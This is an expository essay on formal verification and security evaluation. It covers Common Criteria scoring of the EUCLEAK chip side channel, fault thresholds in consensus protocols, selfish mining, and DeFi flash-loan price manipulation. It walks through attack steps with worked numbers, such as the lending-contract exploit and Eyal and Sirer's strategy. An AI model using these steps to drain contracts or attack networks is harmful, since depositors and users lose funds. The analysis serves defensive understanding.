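The flaw had been in Infineon's chips for 14 years. In that time the chips and the vulnerable library passed about 80 evaluations at the two highest levels of vulnerability testing, AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5. Roche (2025) counts 77 certification reports and 27 shorter maintenance reports in the slides of a talk on the attack. The version in the YubiKey had an EAL6 certificate with extra requirements, so it must have had a formal model of its security policy. Such models typically cover rules such as which program may read which part of memory, and a model that does not represent time cannot show this leak.

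The security target wasn't at fault this time, because the profile lists leakage during normal use as a threat. The laboratory's vulnerability analysis should have caught EUCLEAK. Roche became suspicious because the inversions took visibly different times, which any evaluator with an oscilloscope could have seen. Evaluators may have trusted the inversion algorithm, a form of Euclid's algorithm, because of its reputation. Roche quotes a 2020 paper which notes that a well-known software library uses it to protect against side channels, and that nobody had published an attack on it.

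An automatic check of the constant-time rules would have flagged the loop without any information about attackers, but someone would then have had to decide whether the 32-bit mask gave enough protection. Infineon's fix makes the mask as long as the numbers on the elliptic curve, which is 256 bits for the YubiKey, and does not change the algorithm.

Roche told Infineon in April 2024, and by late July the company had a working correction. In September, BSI announced that German identity cards were not vulnerable, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*. BSI (2024) certified a corrected version of one affected product, a security chip for computers, on 2 October, a month after Roche published. By March 2025 Infineon had made no public statement, and Roche knew of no corrected library for its oldest affected family, which includes the YubiKey's chip. Yubico had switched to its own library in May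 2024, but owners of older YubiKeys can't update them.

### Scoring an attack

At AVA_VAN.5, a product must resist attackers with "high" attack potential. Evaluators rate each attack by giving it points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity and equipment it takes, with more points for harder attacks. European certification bodies share a version of this scoring system for smart cards. It scores finding an attack separately from carrying it out, measures opportunity by the number of chips the attacker uses up, and adds points if the attacker needs programmable sample chips that are hard to obtain.

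With the point values used around 2020, EUCLEAK might score as follows. The category in each row is illustrative, not a laboratory's assessment.

| Factor | Finding the attack | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|
| Time | More than a month: 5 | Between a day and a week: 4 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Expert: 4 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Chips needed | Fewer than ten: 0 | Fewer than ten: 0 |
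| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
| Programmable samples | On open sale: 0 | Not scored |
| Sum | 13 | 12 |

EUCLEAK scores 25 in total. A chip meets AVA_VAN.5 only if every attack on it scores at least 31, so the affected chips should have lost that rating. AVA_VAN.4 requires 25, which EUCLEAK would just reach.

Most of these rows describe an attacker's means, and none describes motive. A prover without models of people could add up the prices and hours. Expertise is less clear-cut because it concerns what someone knows and can do. It doesn't cover what the person wants or believes, and in principle one could define it by a list of techniques, but in practice the evaluator has to judge how well other people would cope. If somebody turned Roche's method into a kit with clear instructions, a merely proficient technician might carry it out in under an hour. That would reduce the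 right-hand column from 12 points to 6 and the total to 19, even though the chip hadn't changed.

The score for knowledge of the product has a similar problem. An attack that needs a secret design document earns more points than one that needs a public document, but only while the document stays secret. The ROCA researchers at first withheld the details when they announced their result in October 2017. Less than three weeks later, Bernstein and Lange (2017) published *Reconstructing ROCA*, a case study of how quickly others can develop an attack from such a limited disclosure. Roche released his method in full, and *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how a client asked the security company NCC Group to reproduce it within months. Anyone who starts from a published report can skip most of the work in the left-hand column.

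### INTEGRITY-178B

Common Criteria also covers software, and its best-known formal evaluation was of INTEGRITY-178B, an operating system kernel from the American company Green Hills Software. INTEGRITY-178B is a separation kernel, which divides one computer into partitions that can exchange information only along permitted routes. In 2007, US authorities published a protection profile for such kernels that assumed sophisticated attackers and required formal evidence that the kernel keeps partitions apart. INTEGRITY-178B was certified against this profile in 2008, at EAL6 with additional requirements.

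For the formal part, specialists wrote a model of the kernel by hand in ACL2, a proof tool, and proved an information flow property similar to noninterference. Reviewers then compared the model with the C code. This comparison was the weak point, because reviewers can misread the code in the same way as whoever wrote the model. For example, a C loop that counts to 300 never ends if its variable can hold only numbers up to 255, because the variable goes from 255 back to 0. If the model uses ordinary mathematical integers, its loop ends after 300 steps, and a reviewer who compares the two line by line can miss the difference.

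Murray and colleagues make this contrast when they stress that their proof applies to the 8,830 lines of C that implement seL4. A proof about that loop would fail, because the checker examines the meaning of C, including the limit of 255. Both seL4's proof and commercial separation kernels exclude devices that write to memory directly. Traditional separation kernels also offer programs no system calls after start-up, which leaves less to verify. An evaluation includes work that no proof about code does, such as penetration tests. Murray and colleagues suggest that evaluators of a system built on a verified kernel should spend their time checking whether the proof's assumptions hold.

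US authorities withdrew the profile in 2011, stating that conformance alone did not give enough confidence that a larger system containing the kernel would protect national security information. For example, if an engineer gives the program that draws the screen access to both a secret partition and one connected to the internet, a flaw in that program can leak the secrets even though the kernel enforces the configuration perfectly. The profile could not have prevented this, because it was written without knowledge of which systems people would build or what those systems would hold.

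### Formal proofs and AI under the newer rules

The US scheme moved away from high assurance levels towards profiles with specific tests for each type of product. Other countries now automatically recognise most certificates only up to EAL2, although European countries have accepted each other's smart-card certificates at higher levels. The current edition of the standard, CC:2022, includes an option called exact conformance, under which a security target must adopt a profile's requirements without adding its own. This makes products easier to compare, but a manufacturer gets no credit for a proof about its code unless the profile provides for one.

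In the European Union, a common certification scheme replaced the national ones for new certificates in February 2025. It has two levels, "substantial" and "high". The "high" level requires vulnerability testing at AVA_VAN.3 or above, so a proof alone doesn't qualify a product for it.

Formal verification may gain more from another European law, the Cyber Resilience Act, which will apply fully from December 2027 and covers most products with software. Manufacturers who follow an official standard will be presumed to comply. In *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts*, June Andronick of the seL4 Foundation reports that the draft standard for operating systems originally didn't mention formal verification. The makers of a verified kernel would have needed weaker evidence as well as their proof, such as a scan of the code for memory errors. The drafters have accepted her three additions, which let manufacturers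 use proofs of functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality, but the standard isn't final.

The same collection announces a panel on why certification schemes still resist requiring proofs. According to the panel's description, regulators won't require a technology before it is mature, and companies won't pay to make it mature until a regulator requires it.

AI systems that help attackers create a different difficulty for evaluators. Alistair Woodman of the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, another speaker at the summit, writes that AI analysis of code was a nuisance in early 2025 and was finding critical vulnerabilities by early 2026. The smart-card points table above has no row for such help. An evaluator could treat the AI system as standard equipment, since anyone can rent one, and rate the attacker as a layman. If a layman with an AI system could both find EUCLEAK and carry it out,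 its score would fall from 25 to 16, the lowest score that counts as any resistance. That may be too pessimistic, because the attacker has to open a case and position a probe by hand. But BSI's certificate for Infineon's corrected chip, issued in October 2024, runs until October 2029, and its rating depends partly on what an unskilled person with a rented AI system will be able to do by then.

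## Consensus protocols and the number of faulty participants

Consensus protocols let a group of computers agree on a value or on the order of a list of transactions. Databases use them to keep copies of their data identical. Blockchains, which are shared transaction records without a central owner, use them to decide which payments count. When a system runs on many computers with different owners, its designers usually assume a limit on how many of the computers misbehave. This limit, called the fault threshold, is the main assumption about the adversary in most proofs about consensus protocols.

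A consensus protocol should be safe, meaning that no two correct participants decide differently, and live, meaning that they eventually decide. A participant with a crash fault stops and sends nothing more. One with a Byzantine fault may do anything, such as sending conflicting messages to different participants. The term "Byzantine" comes from a 1982 paper about generals who must coordinate although some are traitors. According to *Distributed Security* (2026), a 1999 protocol called PBFT showed that tolerating Byzantine faults could be almost as fast as tolerating crashes.

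### Why the limit is a third

Suppose that *n* participants vote, that up to *f* of them are faulty, and that the protocol decides on a value once *q* participants have voted for it. Such a group of *q* voters is called a quorum. Faulty participants may stay silent, so the others must be able to form a quorum alone, and *q* can be at most *n* − *f*. Any two quorums have at least 2*q* − *n* members in common, which is *n* − 2*f* for the largest possible *q*. The overlap has to prevent two quorums from choosing different values:

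- With crash faults, nobody votes for two values, so one common member is enough. This requires *n* − 2*f* ≥ 1, or *n* ≥ 2*f* + 1.
- With Byzantine faults, up to *f* common members may vote for both values, so the overlap must contain at least one more. This requires *n* − 2*f* ≥ *f* + 1, or *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1.

With 100 participants, the protocol tolerates 33 Byzantine ones and needs 67 votes to decide. Any two quorums of 67 share at least 34 members, so at least one shared member is honest and votes only once. If a 34th participant is faulty, 66 honest ones remain. An attacker who can delay messages may split them into two groups of 33. The 34 faulty participants then vote for one value with the first group and another with the second, so both values get 67 votes.

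A typical safety theorem has this form:

For every set *F* of at most *f* participants, and everything the members of *F* might do, no two participants outside *F* decide differently.

The theorem holds even if the 33 faulty participants all work for one criminal, know the whole program and coordinate every message, whatever their goal is. But it doesn't show that only 33 participants are faulty, so anyone who relies on it has to assume this about the real system.

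### Losing the bet

The number of faulty participants can exceed the assumed limit without an attacker. Suppose that 40 of the 100 participants run the same program, and an unusual message makes it crash. The other 60 can't reach the 67 votes needed, so the system stops. If the bug instead makes the 40 vote for two different values, and a network failure splits the others into two groups of 30, each value can get 70 votes.

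A designer who treats failures as independent will badly underestimate this risk. If each computer has a separate 5% chance of failing, the chance that more than 33 fail together is less than one in a billion billion. But if 40 of them depend on one program that has a 5% chance of failing, that chance is at least 5%.

*Majority is not Enough* (Eyal and Sirer, 2013) mentions a shared bug that split Bitcoin's blockchain in March 2013, until the two largest groups of participants abandoned one branch by hand. Participants in Ethereum, another large blockchain, can choose among several interchangeable programs. CoinTurk's *Ethereum istemcisinde Gloas çatalını etkileyen açık için yama yayımlandı* describes a bug in one of these programs that could have made that program's users reject valid signatures and separate from the rest of the network. Developers fixed it and considered an attack difficult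 in practice. BTC-ECHO's *KI entdeckt kritische Sicherheitslücke im Ethereum-Netzwerk* reports that AI agents at the Ethereum Foundation found another bug, which would have let an attacker crash participants remotely through the software that passes messages between them.

The designer would have known about the 40 in advance from a list of which programs the participants run. This information is closest to physical knowledge, since it concerns how real machines fail rather than what anyone wants.

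With bribery, by contrast, an attacker who owns 10 of the 100 participants needs to buy only 24 others. Ethereum's participants, called validators, each deposit money as a stake and can lose it if they break certain rules. Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues (2025), in *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?*, call it a misconception that an attack must therefore cost as much as the total stake, then about 115 billion dollars. They study programs that automatically pay validators for provably departing from the protocol. These departures carry no penalty, so a bribe only has to exceed the rewards that a validator gives up. The forks they describe affect recent blocks, which Ethereum has not yet finalized. To anticipate such attacks, a designer needs to understand incentives, including what validators earn and what a briber could gain.

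One attacker can also control many identities, which is called a Sybil attack. If 100 honest people join a protocol and an attacker opens 50 accounts, the protocol has 150 participants and tolerates only 49 faulty ones. Someone who knows the interface would see this problem, because an outsider can join repeatedly. Bitcoin counts computing power and Ethereum counts staked money, so opening more accounts doesn't give an attacker more votes. Whether anyone would buy a third of the votes again depends on incentives.

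### What researchers have proved

*Systematization of Knowledge* (Bondarev, Ziborov and Yanovich, 2026) surveys more than 20 verified consensus protocols. The table includes several of them, along with two systems that *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examines closely, and the more recent *Shipwright* (2025).

| Protocol and project | Faults | What the proof covers |
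|---|---|---|
| MultiPaxos, in IronFleet | Crash | Safety and liveness of an implementation |
| Raft, in Verdi | Crash | Safety of an implementation |
| PBFT, in Velisarios | Byzantine | Safety |
| PBFT, in Shipwright | Byzantine | Safety and liveness of an implementation |
| Stellar | Byzantine | Safety, and liveness once the network behaves well |
| AleoBFT | Byzantine | Safety while participants and their stakes change |
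| Casper FFG, for Ethereum | Byzantine | Accountable safety and a weak form of liveness |

Only about 30% of the surveyed work covers liveness. One reason is a classical theorem that no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision if messages can take arbitrarily long and even one participant can crash. A liveness proof therefore needs assumptions about timing or randomness as well as a fault threshold. Shipwright's proof also assumes that nobody can forge a signature, as the Dolev–Yao model does.

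*Hydrozoan* (2026) presents a protocol for a mixture of Byzantine and crash faults, with AI-generated proofs in Lean. People audit the statements, and a script rejects unfinished proofs and added axioms. The development also includes examples that show where a simpler design would fail. In one, five participants take turns as leader in a fixed order, and two have crashed. If those two are the first and third, the correct leaders come in runs of one and two, never three in a row. Even when the number of crashes is within the limit, progress can depend on which participants crashed.

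### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca and colleagues looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, a verified data store that keeps causes and effects in order. They spent more than eight months reading and testing the code, partly with a tool that duplicated and reordered packets and produced disk errors. They also checked each system for bugs found in the other two or in unverified systems.

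Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs, none of them in the verified protocols. Eleven were in the shim layer, the code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the operating system. Two were in specifications and three in the tools around the verifier. By contrast, a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs. They warn against comparing the totals, because the verified systems were small research prototypes, but they consider the absence of protocol bugs good evidence that verification works.

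One bug in Verdi's shim allowed command injection. Clients sent commands as text, and the server used line breaks to separate them. A client could put a line break and a second command inside the name of a data item, and the server would carry out both commands. Chlipala's argument against injected code requires a proof that covers everything from the network inwards, but Verdi's proof did not cover the shim.

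Another Verdi bug undermined the fault threshold. If a server had crashed and missed more than 500,000 requests, its recovery made the leader run out of stack memory and crash. The recovering server could then bring down the next leader in the same way, until none were left. The theorem covers crashes of a minority of servers, but here one crash could cause all the others. The faulty function came from verified code, whose proof did not cover memory use.

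The bugs in specifications and tools reduced what a successful proof guaranteed, though they did not make the servers misbehave. IronFleet's server was supposed to execute each request exactly once, even if the network delivered it twice. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the server still passed verification. The developers replied that their specification had never included this property. Because of a separate bug, IronFleet's build tool could report any program as verified if the prover crashed.

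Most of these failures occurred at interfaces and came from gaps in knowledge about how packets, disks and libraries behave. A tester could have found most of the bugs without considering attackers. Fonseca and colleagues later built a toolkit that detects 13 of the 16.

### Making a broken promise expensive

Accountable safety covers the case in which too many participants misbehave. Ethereum's version comes from *Casper the Friendly Finality Gadget* (2017), a protocol that makes certain blocks, called checkpoints, final. Validators sign votes that link an earlier checkpoint to a later one. A checkpoint becomes justified when validators with two thirds of the stake link it to an earlier justified checkpoint. It becomes final when two thirds also link it to the next checkpoint. A validator loses its whole deposit if it breaks either of two rules:

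- Never sign two different votes for checkpoints at the same height in the chain.
- Never sign a vote whose span encloses the span of another of your votes.

Suppose 100 validators have equal stakes and a checkpoint at height 4 is final, so at least 67 validators voted for the link from 4 to 5. Now suppose a checkpoint at height 7 on a conflicting branch also becomes final. If that branch has a justified checkpoint at height 4 or 5, two groups of at least 67 validators voted for different checkpoints at the same height, so at least 34 validators broke the first rule. Otherwise, the branch must skip both heights, perhaps with a link from 3 to 7. That link encloses the one from 4 to 5, so at least 34 validators broke the second rule. In general, if two conflicting checkpoints are final, validators with at least a third of the stake broke a rule, and their signed votes prove it.

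The company Runtime Verification proved this theorem in Coq. It shows that either the decisions agree or a third of the stake is at fault, without assuming that fewer than a third of participants are faulty. A third of the 115 billion dollars at stake is about 38 billion. A prover without models of people could find this proof, but it couldn't determine whether losing 38 billion dollars would deter a hostile government. The penalty applies whether a fault is malicious or accidental, so 34 honest validators with the same bug could also lose their deposits.

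Accountable safety also doesn't guarantee that the system keeps running. The Casper paper says that attackers who control which blocks get proposed could prevent any further checkpoint from becoming final. The Coq proof also covers "plausible liveness", which means that validators can always finalize a new checkpoint without breaking a rule, provided that more than two thirds of the stake follows the protocol, but not that they will. Ethereum combined Casper with a rule for choosing between branches, and *Ebb-and-Flow Protocols* (2020) describes an attack that stopped the proposed combination from making progress, although its final checkpoints were safe.

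### When every participant may be selfish

A fault threshold is of little use if every participant gains by breaking the rules. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer et al., 2005) considers 500 students who store backups on each other's computers. Each student would save disk space by deleting the others' files, so all 500 may deviate, but a Byzantine fault-tolerant protocol tolerates only 166 faulty participants.

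The model has three types of participant. Byzantine participants may do anything, altruistic ones follow the protocol even when it is against their interest, and rational ones deviate only if they benefit. The protocol tolerates up to (*n* − 2)/3 Byzantine participants, even if all the others are rational. In the dormitory of 500 students, up to 166 can be Byzantine and the other 334 rational.

The protocol punishes cheating to give participants a reason to be honest. If a student signs a promise to store a file and later signs a reply with the wrong contents, the two messages prove the offence. Silence is harder to prove, so participants may refuse service to those who don't answer and may impose extra work on those who answer late. Where the protocol allows a choice of messages, it ensures that sending the unhelpful one takes at least as many resources as sending the helpful one.

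The theorem now depends on knowledge of incentives. Aiyer and colleagues assume that they know what rational participants value, that the backup is worth much more to these participants than the resources it uses, and that the participants don't collude. Colluders count as Byzantine, as does anyone with unknown aims, such as a student who enjoys destroying other people's files. A trusted authority also controls who may join, which prevents Sybil attacks.

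### Selfish mining

Bitcoin shows how incentives can undermine a threshold. Its participants, called miners, compete to solve puzzles. Whoever solves one adds a block of transactions to the chain and earns a reward. If the chain splits, miners continue the longest branch, and blocks on the other branch earn nothing. The design assumes that honest miners have most of the computing power, and people long believed that following the rules was also the most profitable strategy for a minority.

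Eyal and Sirer showed that it may not be. A group of miners, called a pool, can keep its blocks secret so that others waste their work:

1. The pool finds a block, tells nobody and starts on the next one.
2. If the others then find a block, the pool publishes its own immediately. There are now two branches of equal length, and a fraction γ of the honest miners continue the pool's branch.
3. If the pool finds a second block first, it keeps both secret. It stays ahead until the others are only one block behind, then publishes its whole branch. This branch is longer, so the others' competing blocks earn nothing.

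Let α be the pool's share of all computing power. Its long-run share of the rewards is

*R* = [α(1 − α)²(4α + γ(1 − 2α)) − α³] / [1 − α(1 + (2 − α)α)].

An honest pool would earn α. Selfish mining earns more if

(1 − γ)/(3 − 2γ) < α < 1/2.

The threshold is 1/3 for γ = 0 and 1/4 for γ = 1/2. The formula gives these shares of the rewards:

| Pool's computing power | Rewards if γ = 0 | Rewards if γ = 1/2 |
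|---|---|---|
| 25% | 19.5% | 25.0% |
| 30% | 27.3% | 32.7% |
| 40% | 48.4% | 52.6% |

If γ is 1, the threshold falls to zero. Eyal and Sirer thought that γ was close to 1 in Bitcoin, because a pool could add many fake participants to the network to spread its blocks faster than anyone else's. They proposed that miners choose randomly between branches of equal length, which sets γ to 1/2.

Above the threshold, each member of the pool earns more as the pool grows, so Eyal and Sirer expected rational miners to join until it had a majority. An honest majority might therefore not last. *Near-Tight Theoretical Bounds for Incentive Compatibility in Bitcoin Mining* (2026) distinguishes a security threshold, which limits how much power an attacker may have before safety or liveness fails, from an incentive threshold, which determines whether following the rules is a miner's best response.

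Once someone has specified the rewards, finding the best strategy is a mathematical problem. A prover with no model of human behavior could derive the formula above, but the result applies only to miners who care only about those rewards.

### A campaign that lost money

In 2025 a blockchain project called Qubic directed its miners at Monero, a currency designed for privacy, and claimed a "51% takeover". Lee and Kim (2025), in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*, reconstructed the campaign from blocks, network traffic and keys that Qubic later disclosed. Qubic never had a majority over a whole day. In the periods that looked like selfish mining, it had about 28.3% of the computing power, and γ was close to zero because its blocks usually arrived late.

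For these values the standard strategy should earn about 24.6% of the rewards, so a miner interested only in rewards would have mined honestly. Qubic attacked anyway, and over the whole sequence of attacks and pauses it got 11,045 blocks, 4.0% fewer than the roughly 11,505 it would have got by mining honestly.

Lee and Kim suggest that Qubic may have wanted publicity for its own token, or may have benefited from weakening confidence in Monero. Prices show no obvious gain, since Monero fell by 1.0% and Qubic's token by 43.2% between 1 August and 17 October. Qubic may still have benefited from the attention, and other attackers may profit from manipulated prices instead of block rewards. One can always call such behaviour rational by adding another benefit to the calculation, but a designer has to know about that benefit in advance.

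A protocol that assumes its participants are rational can work even if all of them would cheat whenever they gained by it, which no fault threshold allows. However, it fails against attackers who gain elsewhere or don't mind losing. Aiyer and colleagues count such attackers as Byzantine, but then the designer has to guess how many there are. Despite its losses, Qubic's campaign against Monero caused many more blocks than usual to be discarded and longer splits in the chain. It failed to take over the currency because it had too little computing power.

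## Lending contracts and price manipulation

Some blockchains also run programs, called smart contracts, that hold money and pay it out according to fixed rules. Most people who call these programs hope to make money, some by taking it from others. Writing a specification for such a contract therefore seems to require knowledge of incentives, even when the consensus protocol works perfectly.

### A loan at a false price

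Price manipulation typically involves three kinds of contract:

- A lending contract holds depositors' money and lends it to anyone who leaves collateral. The program can't pursue a borrower who disappears, so the collateral has to be worth more than the loan.
- A constant-product pool exchanges two currencies. If it holds *x* ether and *y* dollars, every trade must leave *x* × *y* unchanged, and its current price is *y*/*x* dollars per ether. (The dollars are tokens that stand for dollars.)
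- A flash loan contract lends money that the borrower must repay within the same transaction. A blockchain transaction either completes or has no effect, so if the borrower can't repay, the loan never took place. The contract therefore asks for no collateral. Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit*, report that the largest provider offered more than a billion dollars on these terms.

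Suppose that a pool holds 1,000 ether and 1,000,000 dollars, so ether costs 1,000 dollars there, as it does everywhere else. A lending contract relies on the pool's price and lends up to 75% of the collateral's value. Ignoring fees, a trader with no money can do the following in one transaction:

1. Take a flash loan of 1,000,000 dollars and pay it into the pool. The pool now holds 2,000,000 dollars. The product must stay at 1 billion, so it keeps 500 ether and pays out the other 500.
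2. Deposit the 500 ether with the lending contract. The pool's price is now 2,000,000/500 = 4,000 dollars, so the contract values the deposit at 2,000,000 dollars and lends 1,500,000.
3. Repay the flash loan and keep 500,000 dollars.

The trader never reclaims the collateral, which is worth 500,000 dollars elsewhere, so the lending contract's depositors lose 1,000,000 dollars. The trader gets half of that, and the other half goes to whoever corrects the pool's price by buying 500 ether elsewhere for 500,000 dollars and selling them to the pool for 1,000,000.

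Yet each contract meets a specification that a sensible programmer might have written:

| Contract | Specification | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Pool | No trade reduces the product of the reserves | 1,000 × 1,000,000 = 500 × 2,000,000 |
| Flash loan | The contract ends each transaction with at least what it had before | It gets its 1,000,000 dollars back |
| Lending | No new loan exceeds 75% of the collateral's value at the pool's price | 75% of 500 × 4,000 is 1,500,000 |

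A prover could establish all three for every possible sequence of calls.

### The price as a domain hypothesis

The lending contract is safe only if the pool's price is close to the price elsewhere. This assumption is a domain hypothesis, and it doesn't mention an attacker, just as the rule that memory changes only when the processor writes to it doesn't. The contract can't check whether the prices are close. In *Taking undercollateralized loans for fun and for profit*, samczsun explains that a smart contract is isolated from the outside world and has to get prices from some source, called an oracle.

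samczsun, a security researcher, found this weakness in a lending project called bZx in 2019. Its developers took prices from an exchange called Kyber, and only from suppliers that Kyber's staff had approved, since they expected the prices of approved suppliers to be correct. Then Kyber approved a supplier whose price anyone could change by placing an order. One order could make an almost worthless token appear to be worth 10 ether. Kyber, samczsun notes, was still working according to its specification.

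On 18 February 2020, an attacker manipulated two of bZx's price sources, Uniswap and Kyber. Qin and colleagues reconstructed the transaction. The attacker took a flash loan of 7,500 ether and spent some of it on sUSD, a token meant to be worth a dollar. These purchases reduced the price of an ether from 268 sUSD to about 106 on Uniswap and 108 on Kyber. The attacker bought more sUSD on a third market, where the price hadn't moved, and deposited all 1,099,841 sUSD with bZx as collateral for a loan of 6,799 ether. At the undistorted price, the collateral was worth about 4,099 ether, so the lenders lost about 2,700. The attacker kept 2,381 ether, then worth about 635,000 dollars, and paid a transaction fee of 119 dollars.

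*Clockwork Finance* (Babel, Daian and colleagues, 2021) reports that Uniswap, a constant-product pool, commissioned a formal proof from Runtime Verification, which published its specification in 2018. For each possible outcome of an exchange, the proof establishes either a formula for the amount paid out or the conditions under which the exchange fails. The attack doesn't contradict the proof, because the proof doesn't cover how another contract may use the pool's price.

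Proofs about lending contracts also tend to leave the price outside the system they verify. Morpho, a lending project, reports a proof that the amount borrowed in a market can't exceed the amount supplied. *Formal verification of the Morpho Market core logic, in Lean 4* treats price changes as actions of the environment, separate from users' actions. But in the example above, the borrower also changes the price. Whoever opens a market on Morpho chooses its oracle, and Morpho warns that lending works as designed only with a reliable price.

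### Choosing a better price

*SoK* (2021), a survey of exchanges that work like Uniswap, lists two remedies: averaging the price over time and taking prices from sources outside the blockchain. Suppose the lending contract uses a 30-minute average. If the price is 4,000 for 12 seconds and 1,000 otherwise, the average rises only to 1,020. The attacker has to keep the false price up for more than 200 seconds to push the average above 1,333, the point above which ether bought for 1,000 fetches a larger loan than it cost. A flash loan can't last that long, and other traders will keep selling ether to the pool at the attacker's expense. Whether the averaging period is long enough depends on how much the attacker can afford to lose and how much money the lending contract holds, so choosing its length does take some knowledge of incentives.

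Averaging prices leaves a valuation open to manipulation if it also uses current quantities. Warp Finance accepted shares in a pool as collateral and, as *Flashot* (2021) describes, valued them by multiplying the current quantities in the pool by averaged prices. In the paper's example, the pool is worth 2,000,000 dollars before a trade. Afterwards, it holds 2,000,000 dollars plus 500 ether, worth 500,000 dollars at the unchanged average price, so its shares appear 25% more valuable. An attacker used this inflated valuation to borrow too much.

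Outside price sources can also be wrong. In November 2020 the price of DAI, another token meant to be worth a dollar, jumped by about 30% on the exchange Coinbase. The lending contract Compound used Coinbase's price and checked it against Uniswap, which showed the same jump. People who had borrowed DAI now appeared to owe too much, and the contract let others take their collateral to settle the debts. According to Bitpush, this affected 124 users, and prices on Kraken and Bitfinex had stayed fairly stable. A proposal to compensate the users failed, and Decentralise's *Compound's Reimbursement Proposal Fails* reports a general view that the system had worked as designed.

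DDEX, a project that samczsun had warned in 2019, solved its problem by never accepting a DAI price below 0.95 or above 1.05 dollars. That limit would have excluded the jump, but it would also make the contract overvalue DAI if the token really collapsed. Whoever set the limit had to know what DAI was supposed to be worth, which can't be learned from any pool's code.

### The verified pools that lost 100 million dollars

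On 3 November 2025 attackers took more than 100 million dollars from Balancer v2, an exchange, as Bloomberg's *Hack Drains Over $100 Million From Crypto Protocol Balancer* (2025) reported. The verification company Certora had examined the type of pool concerned in 2022. In Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025), it lists what it had proved about the shares that depositors receive:

- The share balances of all users never add up to more than the total number of shares.
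- Nobody can create new shares without an increase in the pool's total assets.

Both statements can hold while a pool loses money. If a pool with 100 shares and 100 tokens loses a token in a badly calculated trade, it still has 100 shares, the balances still add up, and nobody has created a new share.

The calculation went wrong when the code converted the amount a user wanted to withdraw into common units. The code rounded this amount down, so the user paid slightly too little. If each unit of a token counts as 1.1 common units, a request for 9 should count as 9.9, but the code rounds it to 9, and the user pays for about 9% less than they receive. For a request of 9 billion, the error is still less than one unit. According to a comment in the code, the effect should be minimal, and for ordinary trades it was. But users could also trade the pool's own shares, and even owe shares temporarily.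 The attackers exchanged shares for tokens until the pool was nearly empty and the rounding errors were large relative to what remained.

Certora names two properties that would have exposed the flaw. Swapping one token for another and back should never yield more than the original amount, and no operation should reduce the value of a share. Neither requires any information about attackers. Certora writes that it routinely proves such properties for other projects, so it had the knowledge but had not applied it here. It had also simplified the pool's arithmetic to make the proofs manageable, and such simplifications can hide rounding errors.

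The Balancer attack therefore clearly exploited a verified contract, but it is doubtful as an example of price manipulation. BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) calls it price manipulation made possible by lost precision, because the errors distorted the price of the shares. However, if every contract calculated with exact fractions, the Balancer attack would fail, while the attack on the lending contract would still work. Certora's first property doesn't prevent the lending attack either. A trader who pays 1,000,000 dollars for 500 ether can sell them back for exactly 1,000,000, so the pool satisfies the property, but the loss occurs in a different contract.

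### A limit on what anyone can extract

Babel and colleagues proposed a specification that covers several contracts together. It limits how much money anyone can get out of them, whatever they do. Let *s* be the current state of the blockchain, and let *P* be a participant who can build the next block. *P* may choose which waiting transactions to include, put them in any order and add others, but can't alter other people's transactions, because they are signed. The extractable value is

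EV(*P*, *s*) = max over *B* of [ether that *P* owns after *B* − ether that *P* owns in *s*],

where *B* ranges over all the blocks that *P* can build. A new contract composes safely with the existing ones, up to a tolerance ε, if adding it raises this value by at most a factor of 1 + ε.

With only the pool and the flash loan contract, and no other trades waiting, a trader with no money can extract nothing. Adding the lending contract lets the trader make 500,000 dollars. The definition counts only ether, to avoid having to value the dollars, but the trader can use the dollars to buy 100 ether from the pool, even at its inflated price. The extractable value rises from zero to at least 100 ether, so the lending contract fails the test for every ε.

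Taking the maximum matters because an obvious attack may not be the most profitable one, and someone who tests only that attack might wrongly conclude that the contracts are safe. Suppose the trader can get a flash loan of only 200,000 dollars, which buys 167 ether and raises the price to 1,440. If the trader deposits all the ether, the lending contract lends 180,000 dollars, which is 20,000 less than the trader owes. If the trader instead deposits only 38 ether, the contract lends about 41,000 dollars. Selling the rest back to the pool brings in about 160,500, which leaves a profit of about 1,500 after the flash loan is repaid.

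The researchers modeled four real contracts, including Uniswap and the lending system Maker, in K, a framework for writing executable formal models. For Uniswap, they started from Runtime Verification's proofs. Their tool takes a starting state and a list of transactions and tries to prove that the extractable value stays below a given limit. If it can't, it returns a profitable sequence. The models leave out the conditions that make real transactions fail, so some of these sequences wouldn't work in practice. The tool simulates each sequence on a copy of the blockchain and discards the ones that fail.

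The number of possible orders grows very quickly, so the tool checks every order only for blocks with up to nine relevant transactions. For larger blocks it tries 400,000 orders at random. Users must also supply templates for the transactions that *P* may add, and a proved limit covers only transactions that fit those templates.

The researchers extrapolated from random blocks to estimate that reordering trades on three exchanges could have yielded 56 million dollars a month in 2021. In one case, a real trader had made 76 ether, and the tool found a way to make 123. Maker didn't take its prices from Uniswap, but the researchers calculated that if it had, block builders could have extracted about 543,000 dollars in the 20 blocks with the largest forced sales of collateral.

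### Profit, loss and the markets in the model

This definition again treats the attacker as any sequence of actions, and the tool found its strategies without a list of known attacks. Profit is the difference between two balances, so a prover could calculate it without modeling people. Somebody has to decide that taking depositors' money is harmful, but perhaps only once for many contracts. *An Automated Analyzer for Financial Security of Ethereum Smart Contracts* (2022) presents a tool that generates financial properties automatically and found 13 contracts with exploitable bugs.

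Profit isn't always harmful. Babel and colleagues prove that when two constant-product pools have different prices, a trader can always profit by buying from one and selling to the other. Such trades bring the prices back together. An attack on bZx on 15 February 2020 led to a dispute over whether a bug or a design flaw was to blame, because Nexus Mutual insured bZx's users against failures in the code but not against flaws in the design. It eventually paid, because the programmers had intended to check for the price movement that the attacker caused, and a coding error had let the attacker avoid the check. If they had never thought of the check, the users would have lost just as much, but the insurer might have owed them nothing.

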